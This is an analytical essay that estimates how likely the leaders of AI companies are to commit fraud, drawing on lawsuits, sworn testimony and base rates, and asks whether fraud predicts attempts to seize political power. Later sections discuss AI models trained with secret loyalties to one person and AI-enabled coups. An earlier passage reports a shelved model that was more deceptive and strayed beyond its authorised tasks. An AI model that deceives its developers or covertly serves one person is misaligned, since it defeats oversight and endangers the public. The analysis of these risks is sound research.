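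The evidence also differs in strength. A court finding counts for more than a settlement. Sworn testimony counts for more than anonymous comments to reporters because witnesses can be prosecuted for lying under oath, though they can still be biased or mistaken.

### The verdict against Musk

In April 2022 Musk agreed to buy Twitter for about $44 billion and gave up the right to inspect the company first. On 13 May he tweeted that the deal was "temporarily on hold" until he had details about fake accounts. Twitter's shares fell 9.7% that day, and investors who had sold their shares sued him.

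In March 2026, a jury found that this tweet and another on 17 May had misled investors, but it rejected claims that other statements were misleading and that Musk had run a wider scheme to defraud (The D&O Diary, 2026). Fewer than 30 of the more than 7,000 securities class actions filed since 1995 have gone to trial, so hardly any chief executives have a comparable finding against them.

Judge Charles Breyer reviewed the evidence in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Post-Trial Motions* (2026). One of Musk's bankers testified that Musk never told her team to put the deal on hold, and Twitter's finance chief testified that it was not on hold. Musk conceded that he had thought Twitter was full of spam before he signed the agreement. He also had a motive to seek a lower price, because the Tesla shares he was using to finance the purchase had dropped. Breyer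 upheld the verdict on the first tweet. He overturned it on the second because investors had not proved that it cost them money, which leaves open whether that tweet was honest.

The jury could find against Musk if he knew the first tweet was false or if he deliberately disregarded whether it was true, so the verdict doesn't necessarily mean he set out to deceive. He says he believed what he wrote. He appealed in November 2026, arguing that nothing tied the fall in the share price to a falsehood and that many investors probably had not relied on his tweet (Reuters, *Elon Musk asks US appeals court to throw out Twitter fraud verdict*, 2026). One of the investors' lawyers has said Musk might owe $2.6 billion plus interest if he loses.

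Musk has won an important appeal before. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Says Judge's Bias Forced Him to Close Twitter Buyout* notes that Delaware's supreme court reinstated his record Tesla pay package after a judge had twice voided it. Even if the Twitter verdict survives, it concerns a takeover he was making on his own behalf. Although it is strong evidence that he once misled investors, it is much weaker evidence about how he would report a failed safety test at xAI.

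### Musk's settlements with the SEC

The SEC has brought two main cases against Musk, and he settled both without admitting anything. In the first, the SEC (2018) charged him with securities fraud for tweeting that he had secured the funding to take Tesla private. It alleged that he had not discussed specific terms with any potential backer. According to the law firm Shearman & Sterling, Musk and Tesla agreed within days to pay $20 million each, and Musk gave up the chairmanship for three years but stayed chief executive. When investors later sued over the same tweet, a jury sided with Musk. The episode would therefore appear in a count of SEC fraud cases but not in a count of verdicts against executives.

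The second case concerned the rule that American investors who buy more than 5% of a listed company must disclose it within a set period. The SEC alleged in January 2025 that Musk had missed this deadline at Twitter and saved about $150 million by buying more shares before the price rose. The agency had earlier asked him for more than $200 million to settle, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million over SEC Twitter Stake Case*.

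The final settlement was $1.5 million, or 1% of the alleged saving. The SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026) says a trust would pay and the agency would drop its claims against Musk personally. Musk is the trust's only trustee and beneficiary. His lawyer said the outcome had "cleared" him, and the SEC called the penalty its largest for this kind of violation.

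Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the deal in July 2026 despite "serious misgivings" (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk's judge has 'significant misgivings' about $1.5 million Twitter settlement*). She noted that the SEC had never settled such a case with a trust alone, and that it had deleted its demand for the $150 million three minutes before proposing the settlement. Musk had also spent heavily on President Trump's election campaign. These facts don't prove political favouritism, but they make the small penalty an unreliable measure of how strong the case was.

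### Cases involving Anthropic, Google and Meta

Most cases against these three companies are about the company's conduct, though some documents connect its leader to that conduct. The table gives a few of the clearest examples.

| Company | Case | Connection to the leader | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A judge ruled in 2025 that copyright law did not excuse its library of pirated books; it settled for $1.5 billion | The ruling quoted Amodei on avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog" | The same ruling found that training AI on books was lawful |
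| Google | A judge found in 2023 that it had failed to keep internal chats, to stop opponents using them in court | Pichai had asked colleagues to turn off the history of one chat | Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps to keep evidence |
| Meta | In 2019 it settled a privacy case for $5 billion and an SEC case about misleading investors for $100 million | The privacy settlement made Zuckerberg certify the company's compliance himself | Meta neither admitted nor denied the SEC's allegations |
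| Meta | Authors sued over its use of pirated books to train AI; a judge ruled for Meta on the training in 2025 | An internal memo recorded approval after "escalation to MZ" | Zuckerberg testified that he had barely heard of the pirate library |

The two book cases suggest that the leaders of Anthropic and Meta, or people close to them, accepted a legal risk to move faster, but copying books without permission is not fraud. The Google finding is closer to deception, because a court was entitled to see the missing chats. The SEC's case against Meta is the closest to securities fraud, because the agency alleged that the company described misuse of user data as only a possibility when it knew the misuse had already happened.

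Hassabis's record includes little of this kind. In 2017 Britain's privacy regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken data protection law by giving his company, DeepMind, the records of 1.6 million patients. The finding was against the trust, but DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complex the rules were.

Open inquiries are weaker evidence than any of these cases, because investigators have not yet decided whether anyone did wrong. Forty-two state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). In January 2026 California's attorney general opened an inquiry into sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Musk said he knew of no such images of children.

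### Altman's removal and return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. OpenAI's announcement (2023) said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The four directors behind the decision were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; and Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who came from outside the company.

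Staff threatened to leave en masse, and Altman returned within days under a mostly new board, with D'Angelo the only director to keep his seat. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) cited people familiar with the talks over his return, who said Altman had offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. That would be a partial admission, though people sometimes offer apologies just to end a dispute.

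A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had accurately described its reasons when it announced the firing. It found that the board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety, the company's finances or its statements to investors. It also found that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

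The summary leaves open whether Altman misled the directors, which was the central question. If his conduct did not require dismissal, he may have been honest, or may have deceived them about matters WilmerHale considered less serious. OpenAI did not publish the full findings, and the committee that received them belonged to a board formed as part of his return. But the finding about investors suggests that the old board was not reacting to anything like securities fraud.

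*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports Toner's own account, which she gave two months later. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it outright, and that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper favourable to Anthropic, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

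That same month, reporters revealed that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised OpenAI. Altman confirmed that the company's documents contained such a term and apologised. He said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back, and that he had not known about the term but should have. The documents do not settle whether he knew about it.

### Memos and sworn testimony

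In April 2026 the New Yorker described memos that Sutskever, Amodei and others had compiled while they worked at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and Amodei now run companies that compete with OpenAI, but they wrote the memos before that. Commercial rivalry therefore can't fully explain the memos, although colleagues can also be rivals. According to Klonick and colleagues, the reporters also raised allegations, still unproven, about possible fraud and Altman's dealings in the Gulf states.

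Some of the same people soon testified under oath in a lawsuit that Musk had filed in 2024 against Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused them of betraying the company's charitable mission by building a for-profit business. He wanted the court to remove both men and to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm.

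The most specific testimony about safety came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said in a video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". She also said that he was "not always" candid with her and that he set executives against each other. Her claim about the safety review is much easier to check than a general description of Altman's character, because OpenAI's lawyers would know what advice they gave.

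The other witnesses mostly described a pattern. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board about Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". He later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, in what he said was an attempt to save the company. Toner testified that the dismissal had "no one single cause". McCauley described "a toxic culture of lying", according to The Ringer (2026).

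Altman rejected this description. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified. When Musk's lawyer asked whether business associates had called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). He called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had hardly explained it (Quartz, 2026). Lawyers also questioned him about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he holds a stake (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Such dealings are a conflict of interest, but they can be proper if the directors know about them and approve.

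Altman testified at the trial that when his co-founders asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk controlled it and died, Musk suggested that control might pass to his children. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "felt aggressive". Both witnesses also had reasons to be hostile, since Musk was suing OpenAI and ran a competitor.

The verdict did not settle any of this. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding and dismissed the case (Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026)). The jurors did not go beyond the first question on their form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer called the decision "substantive",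 arguing that it showed Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

Even if Musk had sued in time, the jury would not have decided whether Altman lied to his directors in 2023, because that was not one of the claims. It would have decided whether Altman and Brockman broke a charitable trust.

### What testimony from rivals is worth

Suppose we start with a made-up 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a chief executive seriously misled the board, and that a former colleague is three times as likely to give damaging testimony if the accusation is true as if it is false. The ratio is only three because someone who lost a power struggle, or who now runs a competitor, might give such testimony even if the accusation is false.

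Four such witnesses, if independent, would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, bringing them to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. But the witnesses against Altman were not independent. Toner testified that the move to dismiss him began partly when Sutskever confided in her, and the directors then discussed their concerns with each other. If all four were passing on a single set of grievances, we should multiply the odds by three only once, which gives a probability of 25%. Two separate sets would give 50%.

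Praise from allies should likewise count for less. Suppose a board that has just taken back its chief executive would express full confidence in him 90% of the time if he had been honest, and 70% of the time if he had not. Its statement would lower the probability that he had been dishonest only from 25% to about 21%. The verdict in Musk's suit should hardly change the estimate, because it rested on a time limit for suing that applied whether or not Altman was honest.

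These figures show that the likelihood of Altman having misled his board depends heavily on how far the witnesses relied on each other, but we can't use them to estimate that likelihood. One document from someone outside the dispute could be stronger evidence than testimony from several more colleagues who took part in it.

No former colleague of Amodei or Hassabis is known to have testified under oath in the same way, so the lack of such testimony against them is only weak evidence in their favor.

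### Is voluntary restraint a sign of good character?

Some leaders have also given up something to reduce risk. This counts in their favour if a careful leader would be much more likely to do it than a careless one, which is usually true only if it involves a sacrifice. The four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development in September 2026, but this is weak evidence about any of their leaders, because the laboratories gave up almost nothing and none committed to slowing down first.

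OpenAI went further that month when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI lost at least some weeks of sales in a very competitive market. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and selling a model that deceives customers could have been expensive, so a leader who cared only about profit might have made the same choice. The decision may be better evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release than evidence about Altman.

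Amodei announced in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is more informative than one forced by a failed test. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which could directly reduce its revenue.

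The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is a reason to doubt how much it helps the world. The estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic gave up, which is hard to judge from outside. Smaller experiments continued, and the company could presumably use some of the idle computing power to serve customers. The delay also supported Amodei's campaign for a law that would make rivals wait too. But Anthropic had filed to go public a month earlier, and most companies in that position would want to show investors rapid progress.

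Both decisions are modest evidence that the companies take some risks seriously. They are weaker evidence of honesty, since a leader can be cautious about a dangerous model and still mislead the board about it. To judge honesty, we would need to see whether leaders disclose damaging information they could have hidden, such as a failed safety test just before a share sale.

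## Which comparison group fits the leaders of AI companies?

There is so little public information about Pichai, Hassabis and Dario Amodei that any estimate for them has to rely heavily on a base rate. The available rates range from well under 1% to more than 10%.

Amodei co-founded a venture-backed startup, runs a company that has filed to go public, and used to be a research scientist. Fraud rates presumably differ among founders, heads of newly listed companies and former scientists, and no fact about Amodei determines which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

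The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group that still has reliable statistics. A group made up only of AI company leaders is too small to meet that standard. No court has convicted the chief executive of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX of fraud, but zero out of five is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%.

Another philosopher, Alan Hájek, argued in 2007 that no standard theory of probability avoids the problem. In his view, a probability is always relative to a description, so Amodei has one probability of fraud as a startup founder and another as the head of a very large company, and neither is the true one. Anyone judging him still has to decide which to act on. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for one individual.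 An insurer can check its forecasts against thousands of outcomes, but there are very few to check when judging five chief executives.

### The outside view and its misuse

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains why it is still worth looking at a comparison group. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook, whose members privately guessed they would finish in about two years. He then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years. The expert had made the same optimistic guess as everyone else because he had not applied what he knew about other teams to his own.

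Kahneman calls the first kind of forecast the inside view and the second the outside view. He admits that the second forecast was accurate by luck. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, he and Dan Lovallo argue that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Kahneman advises starting from the group's rate and then adjusting for what is known about the case. Some evidence supports this approach. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer studied private-equity investment decisions and found that a whole class of past cases was a better guide than a few familiar ones. This is a reason to distrust comparisons of an AI leader with only Elizabeth Holmes or Sam Bankman-Fried.

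Critics complain that people who claim to take the outside view have often just picked the comparison group that gives the answer they wanted. For example, someone who distrusts Altman can compare him with the founders of failed startups, while an admirer can choose the founders of successful ones. A group's rate deserves less trust when the new case differs from the group's members more than they differ from each other, because the comparison is then only an analogy. By this test, Alphabet and Meta fit easily among large listed companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic fit poorly among startups. They have raised many billions of dollars, while the median accused company in *Venture Fraud* had raised $47 million by the time the alleged fraud came to light.

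Using several groups makes it harder to pick one just because it gives the answer you want. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman suggested looking at more than one group and thinking harder if their rates differ. The rates do differ among the groups that AI leaders could be compared with.

### Four groups in a common unit

The table converts the published rates, where possible, into the share of companies committing an alleged fraud at a given time, whether or not anyone ever discovers it.

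| Group | Published rate | What it counts | Share committing alleged fraud at a given time | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large listed companies | 10% | Estimated companies committing securities fraud in an average year | 7% to 10% | Good for Alphabet and Meta |
| Startups that have raised at least $10 million | 0.48% | Companies committing a fraud in an average year that later came to light | 1.5% to 10% | OpenAI and Anthropic are still private, but far larger |
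| Newly listed venture-backed companies | 8.6% | Companies sued over deception that allegedly began within two years of listing | Very roughly 9% to 18% | SpaceX now; Anthropic once it lists |
| Chief executives removed for misconduct | 0.16% to 1.4% a year | Removals, mostly for conduct other than fraud | Cannot be converted | Poor, especially for leaders whom nobody can remove |

For large listed companies, the lower figure uses the detection likelihood for lawsuits, and the higher one uses the rate that Dyck and colleagues prefer. The range for startups assumes that between one in three and one in 20 of their frauds are detected.

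The estimate for newly listed companies assumes that each alleged deception lasts about two years. If they all began on the day of listing, 8.6% of the companies would be engaged in one throughout the next two years. If they began at an even pace over the two years, the average would be half that, or 4.3%. Dividing these figures by 0.47, the detection likelihood for lawsuits against large companies, gives 18% and 9%. The true figure may well be lower, because lawyers watch new listings closely and many of these suits don't require proof of intent.

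Removals can't be converted because most have nothing to do with fraud, and a dismissal rate doesn't reveal how long the misconduct lasted.

All these figures describe a single moment, and a leader who stays for a decade has more time to offend. The 241 alleged frauds behind the 10% estimate lasted 464 years in total, or about 1.9 years each. If 10% of companies are committing fraud at any time, and each fraud lasts that long, about 5.2% of companies begin one each year. The accounting frauds that Beasley and colleagues studied lasted longer, 31 months on average, which would imply 3.8% a year. At these rates, between 32% and 41% of large companies would begin at least one fraud within a decade. This assumes that past offenders are no more likely than others to offend again. If they are, the share would be lower, because fewer companies would commit the same number of frauds.

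### The chance that at least one company is committing fraud

The public may care less about any one leader than about whether the whole group is clean. If each of five companies has a 10% chance of committing securities fraud at a given time, each has a 90% chance of not doing so. If the companies are independent of each other, the chance that none of them is committing fraud is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times:

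P(at least one) = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

There can be a 41% chance of fraud at one or more companies in the group even if each company is probably innocent. The figure also doesn't help identify which company, if any, is guilty.

Many frauds don't involve the chief executive. The SEC accused the chief executive in 72% of cases by one count and in at most 49% by another. The last two columns below show the results of repeating the calculation with the rate of fraud multiplied by these shares.

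| Rate of fraud at each company | At least one of five companies | Chief executive involved, at 72% | Chief executive involved, at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| 7% | 30% | 23% | 16% |
| 10% | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| 14% | 53% | 41% | 30% |

Both shares may be too high for a company as large as Alphabet, and a fraud there might involve advertising rather than AI.

The five companies are not really independent. They compete for the same investors and staff, and a boom or a crash affects them all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the industry is in a bad state, in which each company has a 55% chance of committing fraud, and a 90% chance that it is in a normal state, in which each has a 5% chance. The average for each company is still 10%, but the results change:

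- The chance that at least one is committing fraud falls from 41% to 30%.
- The chance that three or more are doing so rises from 0.9% to 6%.

Correlation therefore raises both the chance that none of the companies is fraudulent and the chance that most of them are. The expected number of fraudulent companies is 0.5 either way.

It also makes little sense to give all five companies the same rate when they fit different groups. We could instead give Alphabet and Meta the rate for large listed companies, SpaceX the rate for new listings, and OpenAI and Anthropic the rate for startups. Using the low end of each range and assuming independence, the chance that at least one is committing fraud is:

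1 − (0.93² × 0.91 × 0.985²) ≈ 24%

The high end gives 46%. Applying the lower share for chief executives to the first figure and the higher share to the second gives a range of 12% to 35% for fraud involving at least one of the five leaders. This is probably the fairest single range to start from, though it has all the weaknesses of the underlying rates, which count alleged fraud.

### Reasons to raise the estimate

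AI companies are unusually large, fast-growing and secretive, and researchers have studied all three traits.

Company size has the most data behind it but is the hardest factor to interpret. Startups that raise more money face more accusations. Among listed companies with more than $750 million in assets, Dyck and colleagues found that the larger ones were also more likely to face SEC releases and class actions, but no more likely to restate their accounts. A company must correct a material error whether or not anyone wants to sue it, so restatements depend less on how attractive a target it is. This suggests that much of the link between size and alleged fraud comes from accusers choosing big targets. The size of the AI companies is therefore a reason to expect more lawsuits, but only a weak reason to expect more dishonesty.

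*Venture Fraud* found that companies whose revenue had grown faster before listing were more likely to face a class action soon afterwards. This fits the theory that high expectations tempt executives to lie. But the share prices of fast-growing companies can also fall further when growth slows, which may prompt lawsuits even where there was no fraud.

The evidence on secrecy is more convincing. Many startups avoid the filings that would reveal their finances and directors, which leaves gaps in databases. Dyck, Fang and colleagues found that startups with such gaps were generally more likely to begin an alleged fraud. Secrecy should make frauds harder to find, which would make secretive companies look more honest, so the true link may be stronger than the measured one. It is less clear how far this applies to frontier AI companies, because journalists report their valuations and directors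 in detail. The companies mostly keep secret how they build and test their models, so the finding is a better reason to worry about false claims on those subjects than about invented revenue.

Enforcement has also weakened. According to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*, the SEC began only ten accounting and auditing actions in 2025, 68% fewer than in 2024 and about a fifth of the average for the previous eight years. Managers in experiments are less willing to break the law when they expect credible penalties, so weaker enforcement probably raises the risk somewhat. But this applies to every listed company, so it is not a reason to think AI companies are worse than others.

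### Reasons to lower it

Reporters, competitors and politicians watch the leading AI companies more closely than almost any other businesses. This scrutiny could deter fraud, but the best evidence on scrutiny, the Andersen comparison, covers only its effect on detection.

Better detection would still make a clean record more reassuring. Suppose a company starts with a 10% chance of committing fraud.

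| Share of frauds that scrutiny exposes | Chance of fraud if nothing has come to light |
|---|---|
| One-third | 6.9% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 80% | 2.2% |

Scrutiny takes time, so these reductions apply only to frauds old enough for someone to have found them. They also apply only to claims that outsiders can check.

Many people join AI companies because they care about the technology's effects, and they may be quicker to object to deception or report it. Former employees helped expose Theranos, which also claimed an admirable mission. But devotion to a mission can also give people an excuse to lie. None of the fraud studies described here measures which effect is stronger at AI companies, so any adjustment for mission-minded staff, up or down, is a guess.

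Outside evaluators and auditors could eventually justify a larger reduction. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and the safety auditors promised under the White House accord are due by the end of December 2026. They could check claims that the public can't, such as whether a model passed a safety test. Like the auditors who replaced Andersen, they would look at a company afresh, but they have less reason to be suspicious, and the companies choose them. Companies also know about these checks in advance, which may deter deception but gives anyone with something to hide time to prepare.

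The auditors' first reports will matter more than their appointment. Auditors give a leader good reason to be honest if they can demand raw test results and publish failures. If they see only what management provides, they are in the same position as Enron's directors were. Even a good safety auditor may do little to prevent financial fraud, because safety audits don't cover sales figures.

The upward adjustments have more evidence behind them, but much of that evidence may reflect who gets sued. The downward adjustments are plausible but mostly untested. Moving a company's rate up or down by half on these grounds would be reasonable. Cutting it from 10% to 1%, or raising it to 50%, would require evidence about that company, such as a forged contract or an independent audit of its accounts.

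The rates also describe deception of investors, and nobody has measured how often leaders deceive boards or safety regulators. Dishonesty seems to carry over moderately from one part of life to another, so the investor rates are a reasonable first estimate for those deceptions too, but a much more uncertain one. The rates do not measure a leader's willingness to seize political power.

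## Does a rate of fraud say anything about seizing political power?

A company leader can seize political power only if an opportunity arises, the leader takes it and the attempt works. The probability of a seizure is therefore three probabilities multiplied together:

P(seizure) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt | opportunity) × P(success | attempt)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the head of an AI company gets a realistic opportunity to seize political power, a 10% chance that this person then tries, and a 50% chance that the attempt works. The probability of a seizure would then be 1%.

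Whether a leader gets an opportunity to seize power depends mostly on technology and institutions, such as how far one company gets ahead of its rivals and how heavily governments and armies rely on its models. An attempt's success depends largely on who resists it. The rate at which executives defraud investors has little bearing on either. At most, it is evidence about whether a leader would try, which depends on their character and motives.

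We can't use the rate of fraud among corporate leaders as the rate at which they would try to seize political power. If 100 of 1,000 leaders commit fraud, the number who would attempt a seizure could be one or 200. If we assume that anyone willing to seize power would also be willing to defraud investors, then the number willing to seize power can't exceed the number willing to commit fraud. But the number willing to commit fraud could be well above 100, because some people who would commit fraud never need to.

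Proof that a particular leader committed fraud could be more informative. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 leaders would try to seize political power if they could, and that ten of those 20 are among the 100 who commit fraud. Then 10% of the leaders who commit fraud would try, compared with about 1% of the others. Proof of fraud would raise the estimate for that leader from 2% to 10%, so an attempt would still be unlikely.

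### Why fraud might be a warning

The best argument for a connection is that fraud and seizing power both involve deceiving the people who are supposed to supervise the leader. Researchers worry particularly about "secret loyalties", which means training an AI model to serve one person while it appears to follow its published rules. A chief executive who did this would probably have to mislead the board, most of the staff, outside evaluators and government customers. Someone unwilling to lie to a board would be unlikely to try it, but the evidence on fraud suggests that such scruples are far from universal among executives.

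People who are dishonest in their private lives also seem more likely to commit misconduct at work, with roughly two to four times the odds. Nobody has tested whether a similar ratio holds between fraud and seizing power. If it did, someone who gave a typical leader a 1% chance of seizing power should give a leader who had committed fraud a 2% to 4% chance.

Hidden frauds show that leaders can keep a serious deception going for years. Strictly, this is evidence about the chance that an attempt to seize power would succeed, and it comes from how likely fraud is to be detected rather than how common it is. But a leader who has fooled auditors for years may also be more willing to try something bigger.

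Fraud can create a reason to want political power. *coups and autocoups*, a thesis on irregular changes of government, cites research by Cassani that identified human rights abuses and a desire for impunity as main reasons why African presidents tried to outstay their term limits. An executive who fears prison has a similar reason to want control over prosecutors or, like Silvio Berlusconi, over the laws that apply to their own trials.

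### Why it might not be

Most frauds look nothing like the start of a plot to seize power. In about three-quarters of the cases that Schrand and Zechman examined, executives seem to have slid into fraud without planning it, and many probably hoped that nobody would ever find out. They wanted to keep their jobs and keep share prices up when revenue fell short, and seizing political power wouldn't have solved that problem.

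Someone who believes that fraud and seizing power are connected could reply that people may drift into seizing power too. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, says chief executives are quite likely to use their influence over AI to gain a little more power. He is much less sure that one would do something "really egregious", such as making AI systems secretly loyal to them. Even a gradual path eventually requires a step that the leader can't mistake for ordinary business, and executives who slid into fraud are weak evidence about who would take that step.

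Seizing political power has also usually required far more accomplices than committing fraud. A chief executive and a finance chief can falsify a company's accounts with a few helpers, but a government has an army, police and courts that can resist a takeover. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup but failed because he could not win enough support in the military. Yevgeny Prigozhin's mutiny also lacked enough military support.

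Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that advanced AI could weaken this protection, because a small group with exclusive access to it could use AI systems for work that once required many willing people. AI systems loyal to one person would carry out unlawful orders that soldiers and officials might refuse. If this is right, past coups are a poor guide to future ones, and a leader's scruples would matter more because fewer people could stop the leader.

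Davidson gives reasons to doubt that such a plan would work. He thinks an army would probably use hundreds of specialised systems, rather than one general model that directly controls every drone and robot. The plotter's AI would have to help design these systems so that they all ultimately obeyed the same person. Contractors and military security staff, who already worry about foreign spies, might notice. The plotter would also need to be confident that the AI was loyal and had no goals of its own. Companies can make secret loyalties harder to create by keeping the teams that train a model separate from those that test it.

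The remaining objection is that seizing power is a much more serious act than fraud. Far more executives slightly distort their earnings than invent revenue, and presumably far fewer still would overthrow a government. Many people who would mislead an investor would be horrified by the idea. But almost no executive has had a real chance to do so, and the fact that they haven't tried doesn't show what they would do if they expected to succeed.

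The objection is persuasive for typical fraud, such as inflating a sales figure. It is less persuasive for a leader who has deceived a board for years to stay in control, because that conduct is closer to what seizing power would require.

### Do company heads almost never attempt coups?

Heads of companies seem almost never to attempt coups, which could be taken as a reason to think the danger is remote. But the standard data on coups are not good evidence that such attempts are rare. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts only illegal and overt attempts by the military or other elites within the state to remove a country's chief executive, so a business leader who held no public post could not appear in the data as a perpetrator.

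Powell and Thyne started from 14 earlier datasets and rejected about 800 alleged coups. Of these, 167 involved no overt attempt and were mostly plots and rumours, and 18 were the work of foreign governments or mercenaries. Both exclusions are sensible, because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression and a foreign invasion is a different kind of event. But a businessman's attempt would be most likely to fall into these same categories. Prigozhin's mutiny would probably be excluded on two grounds, since he led a private army and said he was not trying to remove President Putin.

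Older history has clearer examples. In the winter of 1910–11, Samuel Zemurray, an American banana trader, financed an armed expedition that helped a former president, Manuel Bonilla, regain power in Honduras. Bonilla's government then gave Zemurray's company generous concessions. Zemurray did not want to govern Honduras himself.

Even if nobody in a group has ever attempted a coup, the true rate may not be zero. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how high it could be. If each person has a probability p of trying, and they decide independently, the chance that none of n people tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

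(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation 3/n works well when n is more than about 20.

| People who had the opportunity, none of whom tried | Rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |

The head of a supermarket chain has no means of taking over the country, so the fact that he hasn't tried is not evidence of restraint. Suppose that none of the heads of America's 3,000 largest listed companies has ever attempted a coup. The first row of the table would put the rate at no more than one in 1,000, but only if all 3,000 had the means to attempt one. If only 20 did, only those 20 count as trials, and the true rate among them could be as high as 14%.

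Hardly any company heads have had a realistic chance of seizing a state, and at least one of those who came closest, Prigozhin, used force. If we counted him as one attempt among a made-up total of 20 people with the opportunity, the rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 25%. Choosing who belongs on a real list would be very contentious. Ambitious people also create their own opportunities, as Prigozhin did by building a private army, so the list would include unusually many people who wanted to seize power.

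### What people with the opportunity have done

Generals, ministers and presidents often have a realistic chance of taking or keeping power unlawfully, so their records may be a better guide than those of company heads.

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010. Of these, 227 (49.7%) succeeded, meaning the plotters held power for at least seven days. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which uses the same definition, reports 491 attempts so far in more than 12,000 country-years, or about 4% per country per year. Powell and Thyne still update their data, most recently for an attempt in Niger in August 2026, and say that substantial revisions are coming.

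The 4% is an annual rate per country, not per person. If five officers or ministers in each country could plausibly lead a coup, the rate would be 0.8% per person per year, or about 8% over ten years. If 50 could, it would be under 1% over ten years. The average also combines very different countries. Africa had 169 of the 457 attempts, while Europe had 12. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) notes that coups tend to lead to more coups, which is another reason not to apply the average to a country that has never had one.

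The success rate of about half is also misleading. Plotters who fail risk prison or death, so they tend to act only when they expect to win. A randomly chosen general who attempted a coup would probably succeed much less often.

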